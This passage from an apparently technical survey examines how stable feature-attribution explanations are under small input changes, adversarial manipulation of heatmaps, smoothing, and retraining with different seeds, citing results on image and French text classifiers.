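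In one example, a classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 before an invisible change and 0.7307 after it, but the gradient heatmaps looked very different. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than gradient methods. Some of LIME's instability may have been sampling noise, because dividing by a tiny distance between inputs magnifies it. If LIME's scores vary by 0.02 between runs and the two inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 20 even though the change in input had no effect on the explanation.

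Yeh and colleagues leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

S(x) = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

This measure stays finite as long as the scores do, and random sampling gives a reasonable estimate of it. However, it depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying all of a method's scores by ten makes the method look ten times less stable.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use proportional changes to make methods with different scales comparable. Their relative input stability, for which higher values mean less stability, is

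RIS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

The formula divides by φ(x) and x feature by feature. The point x′ must be close to x and have the same predicted class. The small constant ε_min stops the denominator from reaching zero, but the numerator has no such safeguard and is undefined if any feature has a score of zero. Two variants replace the change in the input with the change in the network's internal activations or in its raw output.

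The simplest measure is top-k overlap. If Sₖ is the set of the k highest-scoring features before the change and Tₖ is the set afterwards, then

overlap = |Sₖ ∩ Tₖ| / k

Ghorbani and colleagues used this together with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the two complete rankings.

### A correct explanation can fail the test

The model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) outputs the larger of its two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only small changes to x₁ affect the output. At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 has completely swapped the explanation, even though it is correct at both points.

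The next table shows the measures for this one pair of inputs. The SHAP scores use a baseline of (0, 0). The last row is for an explanation that never changes.

| Explanation | Scores at the two inputs | Lipschitz ratio | Distance | Relative input stability | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 100 | 1.41 | undefined | 0 |
| SHAP | (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505) | 1 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0 |
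| Constant | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The constant explanation scores best on every measure although it ignores the model. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own measure. SHAP looks very stable by the first two measures because its scores hardly change, but completely unstable by top-1 overlap because the scores were almost tied, so even a small change can alter which feature ranks first. Integrated gradients with the same baseline gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it does no better than the plain gradient.

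The gradient's ratio has no upper limit. For the inputs (1, 1 − h) and (1 − h, 1), the ratio is 1/h, so it reaches 10,000 when h is 0.0001. The same swap can occur in real neural networks. Many of them consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a single ReLU unit is enough to produce the swap, and a large network has a huge number of them.

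### Attacks on explanations

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers showed that an attacker can deliberately change an explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the change δ to an image that alters the explanation most without altering any pixel by more than ε or changing the predicted class. One version of their attack lowers the scores of the features that originally scored highest, another moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifts the scores towards a region the attacker chooses. They attacked gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that compares the input with a reference input. All three methods gave very different heatmaps for images that looked the same and were given the same predicted class.

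Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the heatmap match a picture of their choice. Starting from the original image, they adjusted x′ over a few thousand steps to minimise

‖φ(x′) − target‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. The researchers did this for six explanation methods with 100 images each. A photograph of a dog got the explanation of a photograph of a cat, and another image got a heatmap that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

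Their account of why this works is geometric. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays the same. For the max model, the contour for an output of 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and our two inputs lie on either side of it. If n(x) is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the greatest curvature in the area and d is the distance between two inputs measured along the surface, then

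‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(x, x′)

The curvature is infinite at a ReLU network's corners, so the bound doesn't limit how much the explanation can change. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore state it for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU given by (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)). The curvature of these networks can't exceed β times a constant that depends on the weights. A smaller β makes the corners rounder and the bound tighter.

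These results show that a ReLU network's explanation can change drastically, but not that the changed explanation is wrong. The attacked image may lie on the other side of a corner, where the gradient really is different. The results are most worrying when an adversary controls the input, for example an applicant who wants the heatmap to draw attention away from a forged part of a document.

### Which inputs count as similar

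A test is fair only if the model treats the two inputs alike, and researchers disagree about how to ensure this. The minimum is to require that the model predict the same class for both. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, say that existing frameworks don't enforce even this minimum. That is true of max-sensitivity, but the formulas of Bhatt and colleagues and of Agarwal and colleagues do require the same predicted class.

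Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar applied five everyday changes to about 70,000 images. On average, the predicted class stayed the same in 34.5% of cases after random noise, 30.9% after a rotation of 15 degrees, 1.0% after heavy JPEG compression, 0.8% after brightening and 0.1% after a sideways shift of 20 pixels. They conclude that without filtering, the prediction would change in up to 99% of the pairs in a test.

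That number is weak evidence about models in normal use. The very low survival rates come from two image collections, CIFAR-10 and COCO, for which the models had no specific training. The models sorted the tiny CIFAR-10 images, enlarged sevenfold, into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the collection they were trained on. For COCO, the models received a new output layer, presumably left with random weights. On ImageNet itself, 63.3% of predictions survived. The figures are also inconsistent, because even the highest survival rates reported for the five changes average only 41%, too low to produce 63.3% for ImageNet. Filtering is clearly necessary, but we can't tell from this experiment how many pairs an ordinary test would lose.

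Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that existing measures often blame the explanation for the network's weakness. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, the network misclassified about half of the copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. An explanation that changes under such conditions may be reporting the network's erratic behaviour accurately. They call an input similar only if it is close to the original and its raw score for the predicted class is also close:

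|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

Their measure is the average distance between explanations over such inputs, which they produce by training a small image generator for each original image.

To test their new measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad network on each of three image collections. On CIFAR-10, for example, the good network was 83.9% accurate and the bad one 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one. The new measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks, which the researchers take as evidence that it evaluates the method independently of the network. This is weak evidence, since an alphabetical ranking would be the same for both networks too. Some methods may be less stable on a badly trained network, so a correct ranking could differ between the two. Kiourti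 and colleagues also deliberately set δ high, so the restriction on the score wasn't strict.

Even a strict limit on the output wouldn't help with the max model, which outputs exactly 1.00 at both inputs and still switches features. The variant of relative stability that uses internal activations handles this case better because the unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is active at (1.00, 0.99) and inactive at (0.99, 1.00). This difference in activations reflects the model's change of method, so the measure allows a larger change in the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on three data sets about credit, bail and income, using 100 test cases from each and 50 altered copies of each case. SmoothGrad was the most stable method by the variants based on activations and raw outputs, beating the others by 12.7% on average. The activation variant requires access to the network's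 internals, and the tester has to choose which layer to measure.

The new inputs should also be realistic. Adding random noise to a table of loan applicants can produce an applicant with 1.03 children. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) propose changes that follow the patterns in the data, and average the results instead of taking the worst case. They require a good measure to give higher stability for realistic changes than for random ones. That difference is plausible, because a model's behaviour is less predictable on inputs unlike its training data, but the measure can't confirm it because it is built on that assumption.

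Whether to measure the worst case or the average depends on the threat. A bank worried about manipulation needs the worst case. A hospital that wants to know whether ordinary scanner noise will change a heatmap can use the average if the noise in the test resembles the scanner's.

### When a heatmap moves by a few pixels

Top-k overlap treats a shift of one pixel like a jump to the other side of the image. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, show that random noise can then look as damaging as a deliberate attack. They give credit for near misses by drawing a window around each of the original top pixels and counting how many of the new top pixels fall inside one:

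local overlap = |N_w(Sₖ) ∩ Tₖ| / k

N_w(Sₖ) contains every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in Sₖ. For integrated gradients on handwritten digits, an attack using Ghorbani and colleagues' method reduced the ordinary overlap to about 40%, but the overlap with 3×3-pixel windows was above 90% because most of the top pixels had moved by only one position.

Overlap is harder to interpret when the windows are larger. On ImageNet images with random noise, windows of seven by seven pixels raised the overlap for integrated gradients from 0.26 to 0.71. Each window contains 49 pixels, so if the 1,000 top pixels are well spread out, their windows can cover almost all of a typical 224 by 224 image. Two unrelated heatmaps would then also overlap heavily. To interpret the 0.71, we would need to compare it with the overlap between unrelated heatmaps, just as we compare a deletion score with that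 of a random ranking.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare heatmaps from before and after the image was altered, and reported that 70% of the answers agreed with the local measure and 30% with ordinary overlap. But they counted an answer as agreeing with the local measure if the person saw no difference, found both maps relevant despite a difference, or preferred the map of the altered image. Because these categories are so broad, the survey is better evidence for the general complaint about top-k overlap than for any particular window size.

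Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark has a similar problem with rotated and shifted images. If a photograph is rotated by 15 degrees, a correct heatmap should rotate with it. They compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel, apparently without rotating one back to align them first, so a correct heatmap gets a lower score because it moved with the object. This probably explains part of their finding that rotation disturbs explanations more than noise does.

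It may also favour Grad-CAM, which enlarges a seven-by-seven grid, so its blurry maps still overlap after a small movement. Grad-CAM was the most stable method in every combination of model and image collection. On ImageNet its combined score was 0.72, against 0.46 for integrated gradients and 0.33 for LIME. The combined score averages three measures, which can give different results. Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.97, but the overlap of its top 100 values was only 0.31. Overlap here is the share of all values in either top 100 that were in both.

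### Requiring the explanation to change when the prediction does

*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) proposes a measure that rewards an explanation for being sensitive to the same parts of an image as the prediction, rather than simply for staying the same. The measure divides the image into patches and hides random selections of them thousands of times, each time recording how much the prediction changes and how similar the new explanation is to the original. It then uses these records to compute how strongly each patch affects the prediction and the explanation. The score is the rank correlation between these two sets of effects.

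On handwritten digits, every method except Grad-CAM averaged above 0.6, where 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, with a network trained to 93.2% accuracy, DeepLIFT scored 0.351, Grad-CAM 0.052 and layer-wise relevance propagation −0.012. Random explanations should score about zero, so Grad-CAM did little better than chance on a dataset where Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found it the most stable method. The two results are compatible, because a map that barely changes when the input changes slightly may also fail to change when something important does. But the two studies also used different networks, and Grad-CAM was among the best methods in Tan's test on ImageNet, which used another type of network.

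Tan's test hides 80% of the image at a time, so the altered images look unlike the training data, as they do in the deletion test. The changes are also too large for it to test input stability. It is useful alongside a stability test because it can reveal when a method is stable only because its explanations don't depend on the model.

### Smoothing and its cost in faithfulness

The most common way to make an explanation more stable is to average it over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input of the max model. At (1.00, 0.99), x₁ is larger in 53% of the copies, so the averaged gradient is (0.53, 0.47). At (0.99, 1.00), it is (0.47, 0.53). The Lipschitz ratio for the pair falls from 100 to 5.6. However, x₂ now has a score of 0.47 at (1.00, 0.99), where changing it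 slightly does not change the model's output.

Whether smoothing makes the explanation less faithful depends on the size of the changes it is supposed to predict. Suppose we start from (1.00, 0.99), move one feature at a time up or down, and calculate the infidelity (the average squared error). If each move is 0.001, the plain gradient makes no errors, while the smoothed one is wrong by almost half the size of the move every time. If each move is 0.1, the infidelity is 0.0041 for the plain gradient and 0.0020 for the smoothed one. The plain gradient does worse here because it ignores that x₂ determines the output once it exceeds x₁, which happens if x₂ rises or x₁ falls by 0.1.

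Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation varies much more than the model does around an input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. They also prove that smoothing lowers both sensitivity and infidelity under certain conditions. In their experiments on handwritten digits, smoothing reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For integrated gradients on ImageNet, it reduced sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.48, but infidelity only from 0.24 to 0.23. Infidelity didn't rise in any of their comparisons.

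Other evidence is less favourable to smoothing. Subhash and colleagues cite work in which it drastically reduced faithfulness. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful, as measured by Bhatt and colleagues' correlation.

The choice of measure may explain part of this disagreement, because only infidelity depends on the size of the scores. If a gradient's scores are too large, averaging can shrink them and reduce the squared error without better showing which features matter most. The amount of smoothing also matters, and Yeh and colleagues claim a benefit only for modest amounts. As the noise increases, the max model's explanation approaches (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, which is perfectly stable but doesn't depend on the input. Anyone who smooths an explanation should therefore measure its faithfulness to the original model before and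 after, preferably with a test that isn't affected by the size of the scores.

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network instead of averaging over noisy copies of the input. They replace its ReLU units with softplus units to compute the explanation, but still use the original network for predictions. This recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images and made new attacks much harder. It takes one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. However, the scores describe a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. If the softplus parameter β is small, the difference could be substantial, and a stability test won't detect it.

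### Changing the model, and proving a limit

Another option is to train the model so that its explanations are stable. One method penalizes the model during training when its integrated gradients change too much around an example. Another is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to mislead it. Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered both the sensitivity and the infidelity of gradient explanations. This makes sense because adversarial training smooths the model itself, so an accurate explanation should change less when the input changes slightly.

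The benefit seems to depend on the dataset. Kamath and colleagues found that both kinds of training made integrated gradients more stable on small image datasets. On ImageNet, however, adversarial training had mixed effects on top-k overlap under random noise.

| Method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 |

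Retraining also can't help someone explain a decision the old model has already made. An explanation of the new model may be wrong about the old one, even if it is stable and faithful to the new model.

All the tests above can miss a damaging change, because they try only some of the possible inputs. A mathematical guarantee covers all of them. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves one for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. For any two inputs,

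‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The constant L is proportional to the model's steepest gradient and inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, and it doesn't grow with the number of features. Halving L for a given model therefore requires doubling the noise, so a stronger guarantee requires averaging the explanation over a wider area. The proof applies to the exact average, but in practice SmoothGrad estimates it from a limited number of noisy copies.

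The guarantee also limits only how far the scores move, so two features with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks, as they did for SHAP in the max example. A lender that reports only the top-ranked reason for refusing a loan could give different reasons to two almost identical applicants, even though the scores satisfy the bound.

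## Testing stability when the model is retrained

Retraining can change an explanation even when the input stays exactly the same. If a lender trains its model again on the same data, the new model may refuse the same applicant for a different stated reason. To find out how much explanations vary in this way, a tester has to train the model many times and compare the results. Researchers at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, developed a procedure for this that deals with most of the obvious objections. Bogaert and colleagues applied it to CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, which they trained further (fine-tuned) to tell news articles from opinion pieces:

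1. Fine-tune the model 200 times on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the random seed.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on 1,000 articles that it did not see in training.
3. Keep 100 models whose accuracies do not differ significantly.
4. Find compatible inputs, which are texts that all of these models put in the same class.
5. Explain every model's prediction for such a text with layer-wise relevance propagation.
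6. Compare the 100 lists of scores.

Step 3 uses a z test on the best accuracy in the set, a, and the worst, b:

z = |a − b| / √( p(1 − p) / n ), where p = (a + b) / 2

Here n is the number of test articles, and the models count as equivalent if z is below 1.96. The accuracies of all 200 models ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, which gives a z of 5.0, so the full set does not count as equivalent. The 100 models with the closest accuracies ranged from 95.0% to 95.7%, which gives a z of 1.05, so they do.

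The usual formula for comparing two proportions has 2p(1 − p) under the square root, because both accuracies are uncertain. Leaving out the 2 makes z about 40% larger, so this filter is stricter than the standard one. More importantly, the result depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 articles, a gap of up to about 1.3 percentage points passes, but with 100,000 only 0.13 points would. "Equivalent" therefore means that the difference in accuracy is too small to detect with this test set.

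### What each step rules out

The seed controls the order of the training articles, the starting weights of the new layers that turn CamemBERT's output into a class, and dropout, which temporarily switches off random units so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Nobody can say in advance that one seed is better than another, but some give more accurate models. Without the accuracy filter, a critic could answer that we should just explain the most accurate model.

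The filter for compatible inputs is necessary because models that predict different classes should have different explanations. Loncour (2025), in *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, adds that the models' shared prediction doesn't have to be correct. Layer-wise relevance propagation suits step 5 because, unlike LIME, it always produces the same scores for the same model and input.

The procedure uses only texts on which 100 models agree. These are presumably among the easier texts, so the results provide little evidence about borderline cases, where people may want an explanation most.

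### Measuring the agreement

The scores for one text form a table with a row for each of m seeds and a column for each of n words. If a(s, w) is the score that the model with seed s gives to word w, then *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, summarises the table with three quantities:

signal = variance over words of [ mean over seeds of a(s, w) ]

noise = mean over words of [ variance over seeds of a(s, w) ]

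signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal is large when the average explanation clearly separates important words from unimportant ones, and the noise is large when a typical word's score changes a lot from seed to seed.

In 2025, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, showed that this ratio can miss serious disagreement. They proposed the mean correlation with the mean explanation:

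MCWME = 1/m × Σₛ corr( explanation of model s , average explanation of other models )

A value of 1 means all the explanations have the same shape, and random explanations score about 0. The average excludes model s because its explanation would otherwise be correlated partly with itself.

Suppose we have explanations from three models for the same three-word text. The next table shows three possible outcomes, with each model's scores for the words in brackets.

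| Case | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Signal | Noise | Ratio | MCWME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, similar sizes | (2.9, 1.9, 0.9) | (3, 2, 1) | (3.1, 2.1, 1.1) | 0.67 | 0.007 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Same order, different sizes | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | (4, 3, 2) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Different orders | (2, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | (4, 2, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.46 |

The signal-to-noise ratio is the same for the last two cases, although the models all rank the words identically in one and produce three different rankings in the other. Each column contains the same numbers in both cases, shuffled between the seeds, so the averages and variances are the same. The correlation does differ between these two cases, but it is 1.00 for both of the first two, even though the third word's score ranges from 0 to 2 in the second. Adding the same amount to all of a model's scores doesn't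 change the correlation.

The correlation is therefore the better measure for someone who only needs to know which words matter most. Neither measure shows which words cause the instability, so Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert also recommend drawing a box plot of each word's scores. To compute a confidence interval for the correlation, they convert each model's correlation r to arctanh(r), which is closer to normally distributed, take the average plus or minus 2σ/√m, and convert the two limits back.

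A middling correlation can also hide the fact that the models fall into groups with different explanations. If half of a large set of models give the scores (1, 0, 0) and the other half give (0, 1, 0), the average is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which matches neither group, and the MCWME is 0.5. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert leave open whether real explanations form clusters like this.

The same example shows that an MCWME is higher than the average correlation between individual models. Two models from the same half correlate at 1 and two from different halves at −0.5, so the average over all pairs is about 0.25. With many models whose scores have similar spreads, the MCWME is roughly the square root of this average. An MCWME of 0.7 therefore means that two randomly chosen models correlate at only about 0.5 on average.

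### What the experiments on text classifiers found

Bogaert and colleagues' original experiment compared pairs of models directly. For one short news text, the explanations of equivalent models correlated at 0.13 to 0.15, depending on how they chose the 100 models. For a second text of similar length, the correlation was 0.38 to 0.42. On the later MCWME scale, these ranges would be roughly 0.35 to 0.39 and 0.62 to 0.65. The explanations differed widely for both texts, and the gap between the two results shows that stability measured on one text may not hold for another.

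The disagreement was also visible in the explanations for an article about a parliamentary motion. Two of the models emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third emphasised the nouns for political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three models correctly classified the article as news, but a reader would draw quite different conclusions from these explanations about how the classifier works.

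For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a much simpler model, on 19 features of the text, such as the proportion of adjectives. Training it always produces the same solution, so its explanations never vary, but it was only 88.9% accurate.

Stability also depends on how much of the model is changed by training. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared fully fine-tuned models with "frozen" ones, in which training adjusted only the final classification layers. The frozen models' explanations were much more stable. For a 51-word text, explanations limited to the seven top-scoring words contained only ten different words across 100 frozen models, while those for the fine-tuned models contained most of the words in the text. This is expected, since the frozen models share nearly all their weights. Freezing helps in practice only if the frozen model is accurate enough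 for the task.

Loncour and colleagues looked for the causes using artificial texts with known answers. They generated 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes, one always containing the name "John" and the other always containing "James". All 100 equivalent models classified the test sentences perfectly, and their layer-wise relevance propagation explanations were almost perfectly stable, with high scores only for the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered the stability slightly. These results show that explanations can stay nearly the same across seeds when a single word decides the class.

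They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still made no mistakes, but the MCWME for that class fell to around 0.7. The method can only score words that are in the text, but the true reason for the prediction is a word that isn't there. So at least some of the instability in this case comes from the format of the explanation, not from the models learning different rules.

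Loncour and colleagues found that the average explanation gave more importance to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replaced word. The neighbouring words might be a real clue, because a random word in place of a name often makes a sentence odd. But the first and last words have no obvious bearing on the class. Part of the 0.7 correlation may therefore be agreement on something meaningless, so a fairly high correlation does not guarantee that the explanation is right.

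In their third experiment, Loncour and colleagues compared the original task of separating news from opinion with another realistic task, separating arXiv abstracts on astrophysics from those on number theory. Stability differed significantly between the tasks, and by more than it had between classes or after shuffling. They suggest that the scientific abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, while telling news from opinion depends on subtler relations between words. The models were also more accurate on the abstracts, at 99.8% against about 96%.

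An easy task can still have unstable explanations. The class without "John" was just as easy as the class with it, but its explanations were much less stable. Loncour's earlier thesis, which compared the news task with film reviews, also concluded that difficulty and stability are separate, although the length and coherence of a text do affect stability. The two tasks in the later experiment also differ in language and length, since the abstracts average 148 word pieces and the French articles average 339. Distinctive vocabulary is a plausible cause of the difference in stability, but this comparison can't isolate its effect.

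In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's explanations vary less than models' do. They had up to 42 French speakers highlight the passages that made them classify ten short texts as news or opinion, and compared the highlighting with the explanations of 100 equivalent models. The models were not systematically more variable than the people. People agreed more about the most important words, while the models agreed more when the comparison covered every word. People were also more consistent on opinion texts, and the models on news. These results help put a correlation of 0.4 in context, but ten texts are a small sample. Two people who highlight different words may also each be reporting their own reasons correctly, so we can't use human disagreement to decide how much variation to accept from a model.

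### Earlier tests and what their numbers mean

Researchers had noticed the problem several years earlier, using fewer models and different measures. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained two copies of each classifier with different starting weights in the final layers. When both copies made the same prediction for a text, they took the highest-scoring quarter of the words in each explanation and divided the number of words in both sets by the number in either set. They also compared a trained model with an "untrained" one, whose final layers had random weights. The table gives averages over four language models and four data sets.

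| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 68% on this measure means that the trained models shared about four-fifths of their top words. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%, so the models agreed far more than they would by chance. More worryingly, the first trained model's gradient scores agreed with those of an untrained model just as well as with those of the second trained model. However, Zafar and colleagues made the untrained model by randomising only the final layers of the first trained model, so those two shared all the lower layers, whereas the second trained model had been fine-tuned separately. The comparison still suggests that gradient scores depend heavily on the lower layers and little on the final decision.

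Integrated gradients was the least stable method in this test, although it was more faithful than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad when Zafar and colleagues deleted the top-ranked words. A method's rank on one test therefore doesn't predict its rank on the other. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) later trained classifiers to react less to small input changes. They reported consistent gains on both of Zafar and colleagues' tests, but training took 2.1 times as long.

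For medical images, the best-known figure is a consistency of 33%. In 2022, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a standard image classifier several times to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. For each pair of models, they then trained a second, simple classifier to look at an explanation and guess which of the two models it came from. If M is the accuracy of those guesses, then

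consistency = 1 − average over pairs of 2 × |M − 0.5|

The consistency was 0.33 with SHAP explanations, which means the guesses were right about 83% of the time, and 0.17 with integrated gradients. On images of handwritten digits, it was 0.94 for a support vector machine, whose training has a single best solution, so the guesses were barely better than chance.

The measure shows how easily a classifier can tell two sets of explanations apart, not how far apart they are, so the result does not mean that the explanations of the X-rays were one-third the same. If model B always gave one corner pixel a slightly higher score than model A did, the classifier could tell their explanations apart perfectly, and the consistency would be zero even if the two heatmaps looked identical. This may be part of the reason several networks scored exactly zero on handwritten digits. The measure also includes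 test images on which the two models disagree about the diagnosis. The models were only about 76% accurate, so some of the differences between explanations probably reflect different predictions. However, Watson and colleagues show that the heatmaps differed over the lungs and heart as well as in the background, so the effect is not just an artifact of the measure.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, changed the training data instead of only the seed. They divided a collection of images into five parts and trained five models, each on a different four of the parts. They compared explanations of an image only if one of the two models had not seen it in training. Their first measure, mean generalisability, uses pairs of models that both classify the image correctly:

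MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance between the explanations)

The distance between two heatmaps is one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. Taking the absolute value is questionable because heatmaps that rank the pixels in exactly opposite orders then have a distance of zero, as if they were identical.

Their second measure, relative consistency, is more original. It also includes pairs in which only one model is right, and measures how well a threshold separates their distances from those of pairs in which both are right. A score of 1 means perfect separation. An explanation that never changes can't score well, because its distance is always zero, so the measure avoids the main weakness of most stability tests. On 50 classes of ImageNet photographs, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues scored 0.59 and SmoothGrad scored 0.02.

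The consistency of explanations depended as much on the model as on the explanation method. Fel and colleagues also trained networks whose output can't change faster than their input. On small photographs, the relative consistency of SmoothGrad rose from 0.15 for an ordinary network to 0.90 for a constrained one, and that of integrated gradients rose from 0.11 to 0.60, while accuracy stayed similar. Limiting how fast a model's output can change seems to make explanations more stable under retraining, as it does when the input changes slightly.

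Fel and colleagues then deliberately damaged their models by adding noise to the weights or training on wrong labels. Both of their measures fell, but faithfulness correlation hardly changed. They conclude that faithfulness is not enough to make an explanation trustworthy. However, an explanation can accurately describe a bad model, so the result does not show a fault in the faithfulness measure.

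### Separating the seed from sampling and data

When a tester retrains a model and gets a different explanation, the cause may be a different random seed, a change in the training data, or different samples drawn by the explanation method. To measure the effect of one, the tester has to hold the others constant.

| Source of variation | Keep the same | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The method's own sampling | The trained model and the input | The seed of the explanation method |
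| Training randomness | The training data, the input and the method's seed | The training seed |
| Training data | The input and the method's seed | The training examples, with several training seeds for each version |

The last row needs several training seeds because shuffling different data with the same seed still produces a different course of training, so reusing the seed doesn't hold the randomness fixed.

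Whang and Stoyanovich (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, varied both the training seed and the seed that SHAP uses for sampling. On smaller data sets, disagreement between explanations generally came more from the model than from SHAP's sampling, but on larger ones it came more from the sampling. The disagreement persisted even for high-confidence predictions. Zafar and colleagues used a sampling version of SHAP in their earlier study, so some of the disagreement they found between two trained models may have come from sampling rather than training. Drawing more samples would reduce that part, but not the part caused by the training seed.

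*Explanation Bias is a Product*, a 2025 paper, similarly separates the effects of the model and the explanation method on explanation bias, the tendency to favour certain words or positions. It fine-tuned ten models with different seeds and measured how much this bias varied between them. It then compared different explanation methods on the same model. The methods differed in their bias, so some of what looks like a model's preference comes from the explanation method.

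Caraker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the random seed from that of the data. When they divided the data into new training and test sets for each run, the order of importance was unstable for 162 pairs of features (37% of all pairs). When they trained 50 models with both sets fixed, 102 pairs (23%) were still unstable. Dividing 102 by 162, they attribute about 63% of the instability to randomness in the model and the rest to the changing test set. The 102 pairs are solid evidence that changing the seed alone can reorder features. It is less certain that the changing test set explains the other 60 pairs, because each new division also changes the training data.

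Changing the type of model is a larger step than any of these. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP explanations across 24 data sets, using only cases in which two models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Explanations agreed strongly between models of the same type, but much less between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both types classified a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions in one explanation and age in the other. A seed test can't detect this problem because it only compares models of the same type. A bank whose explanations pass the test might still have reported different reasons if it had chosen another type of model.

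### Less detailed explanations are more stable

Explanations that identify broad groups of features may survive retraining better than those that identify single features. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, July 2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes one customer at a time. The study used four seeds for each of six versions of the system and computed gradient scores for the 50 customers. The same customer was ranked most important in two copies of the same version in 50% to 52% of cases. Random choices would match only 2% of the time, but a dispatcher relying on the explanation would still see the top customer change after about half of all retrainings.

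Afifi suggests that many customers have nearly equal scores, so small differences between models can change their order. The order may also change because the copies made different decisions. They agreed on the second-best choice only about 51% of the time. Afifi does not report restricting the comparison to steps where the copies made the same decision, so the inputs were not necessarily compatible by the UCLouvain standard.

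When Afifi added up the scores within groups, such as time windows or vehicle capacity, the copies had the same top group in 63% to 99% of cases. But the most stable version, at 99%, used the type of network that did worst on another test, which deleted the top-ranked customer. This changed the trained network's decisions 47% of the time, but it also changed those of a copy with random weights 27% of the time. For the other types of network with random weights, decisions changed only 12% to 14% of the time. Some of that network's explanation therefore seems to come from its architecture, which is the same for every seed, and this may be why the top group hardly ever changed.

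*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, also found stable results across seeds after summarising its heatmaps by region, even though the heatmaps can vary. Such summaries are more stable but less detailed. Knowing that time windows mattered is less useful to a dispatcher than knowing which customer's time window mattered.

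### How far the results apply to larger models

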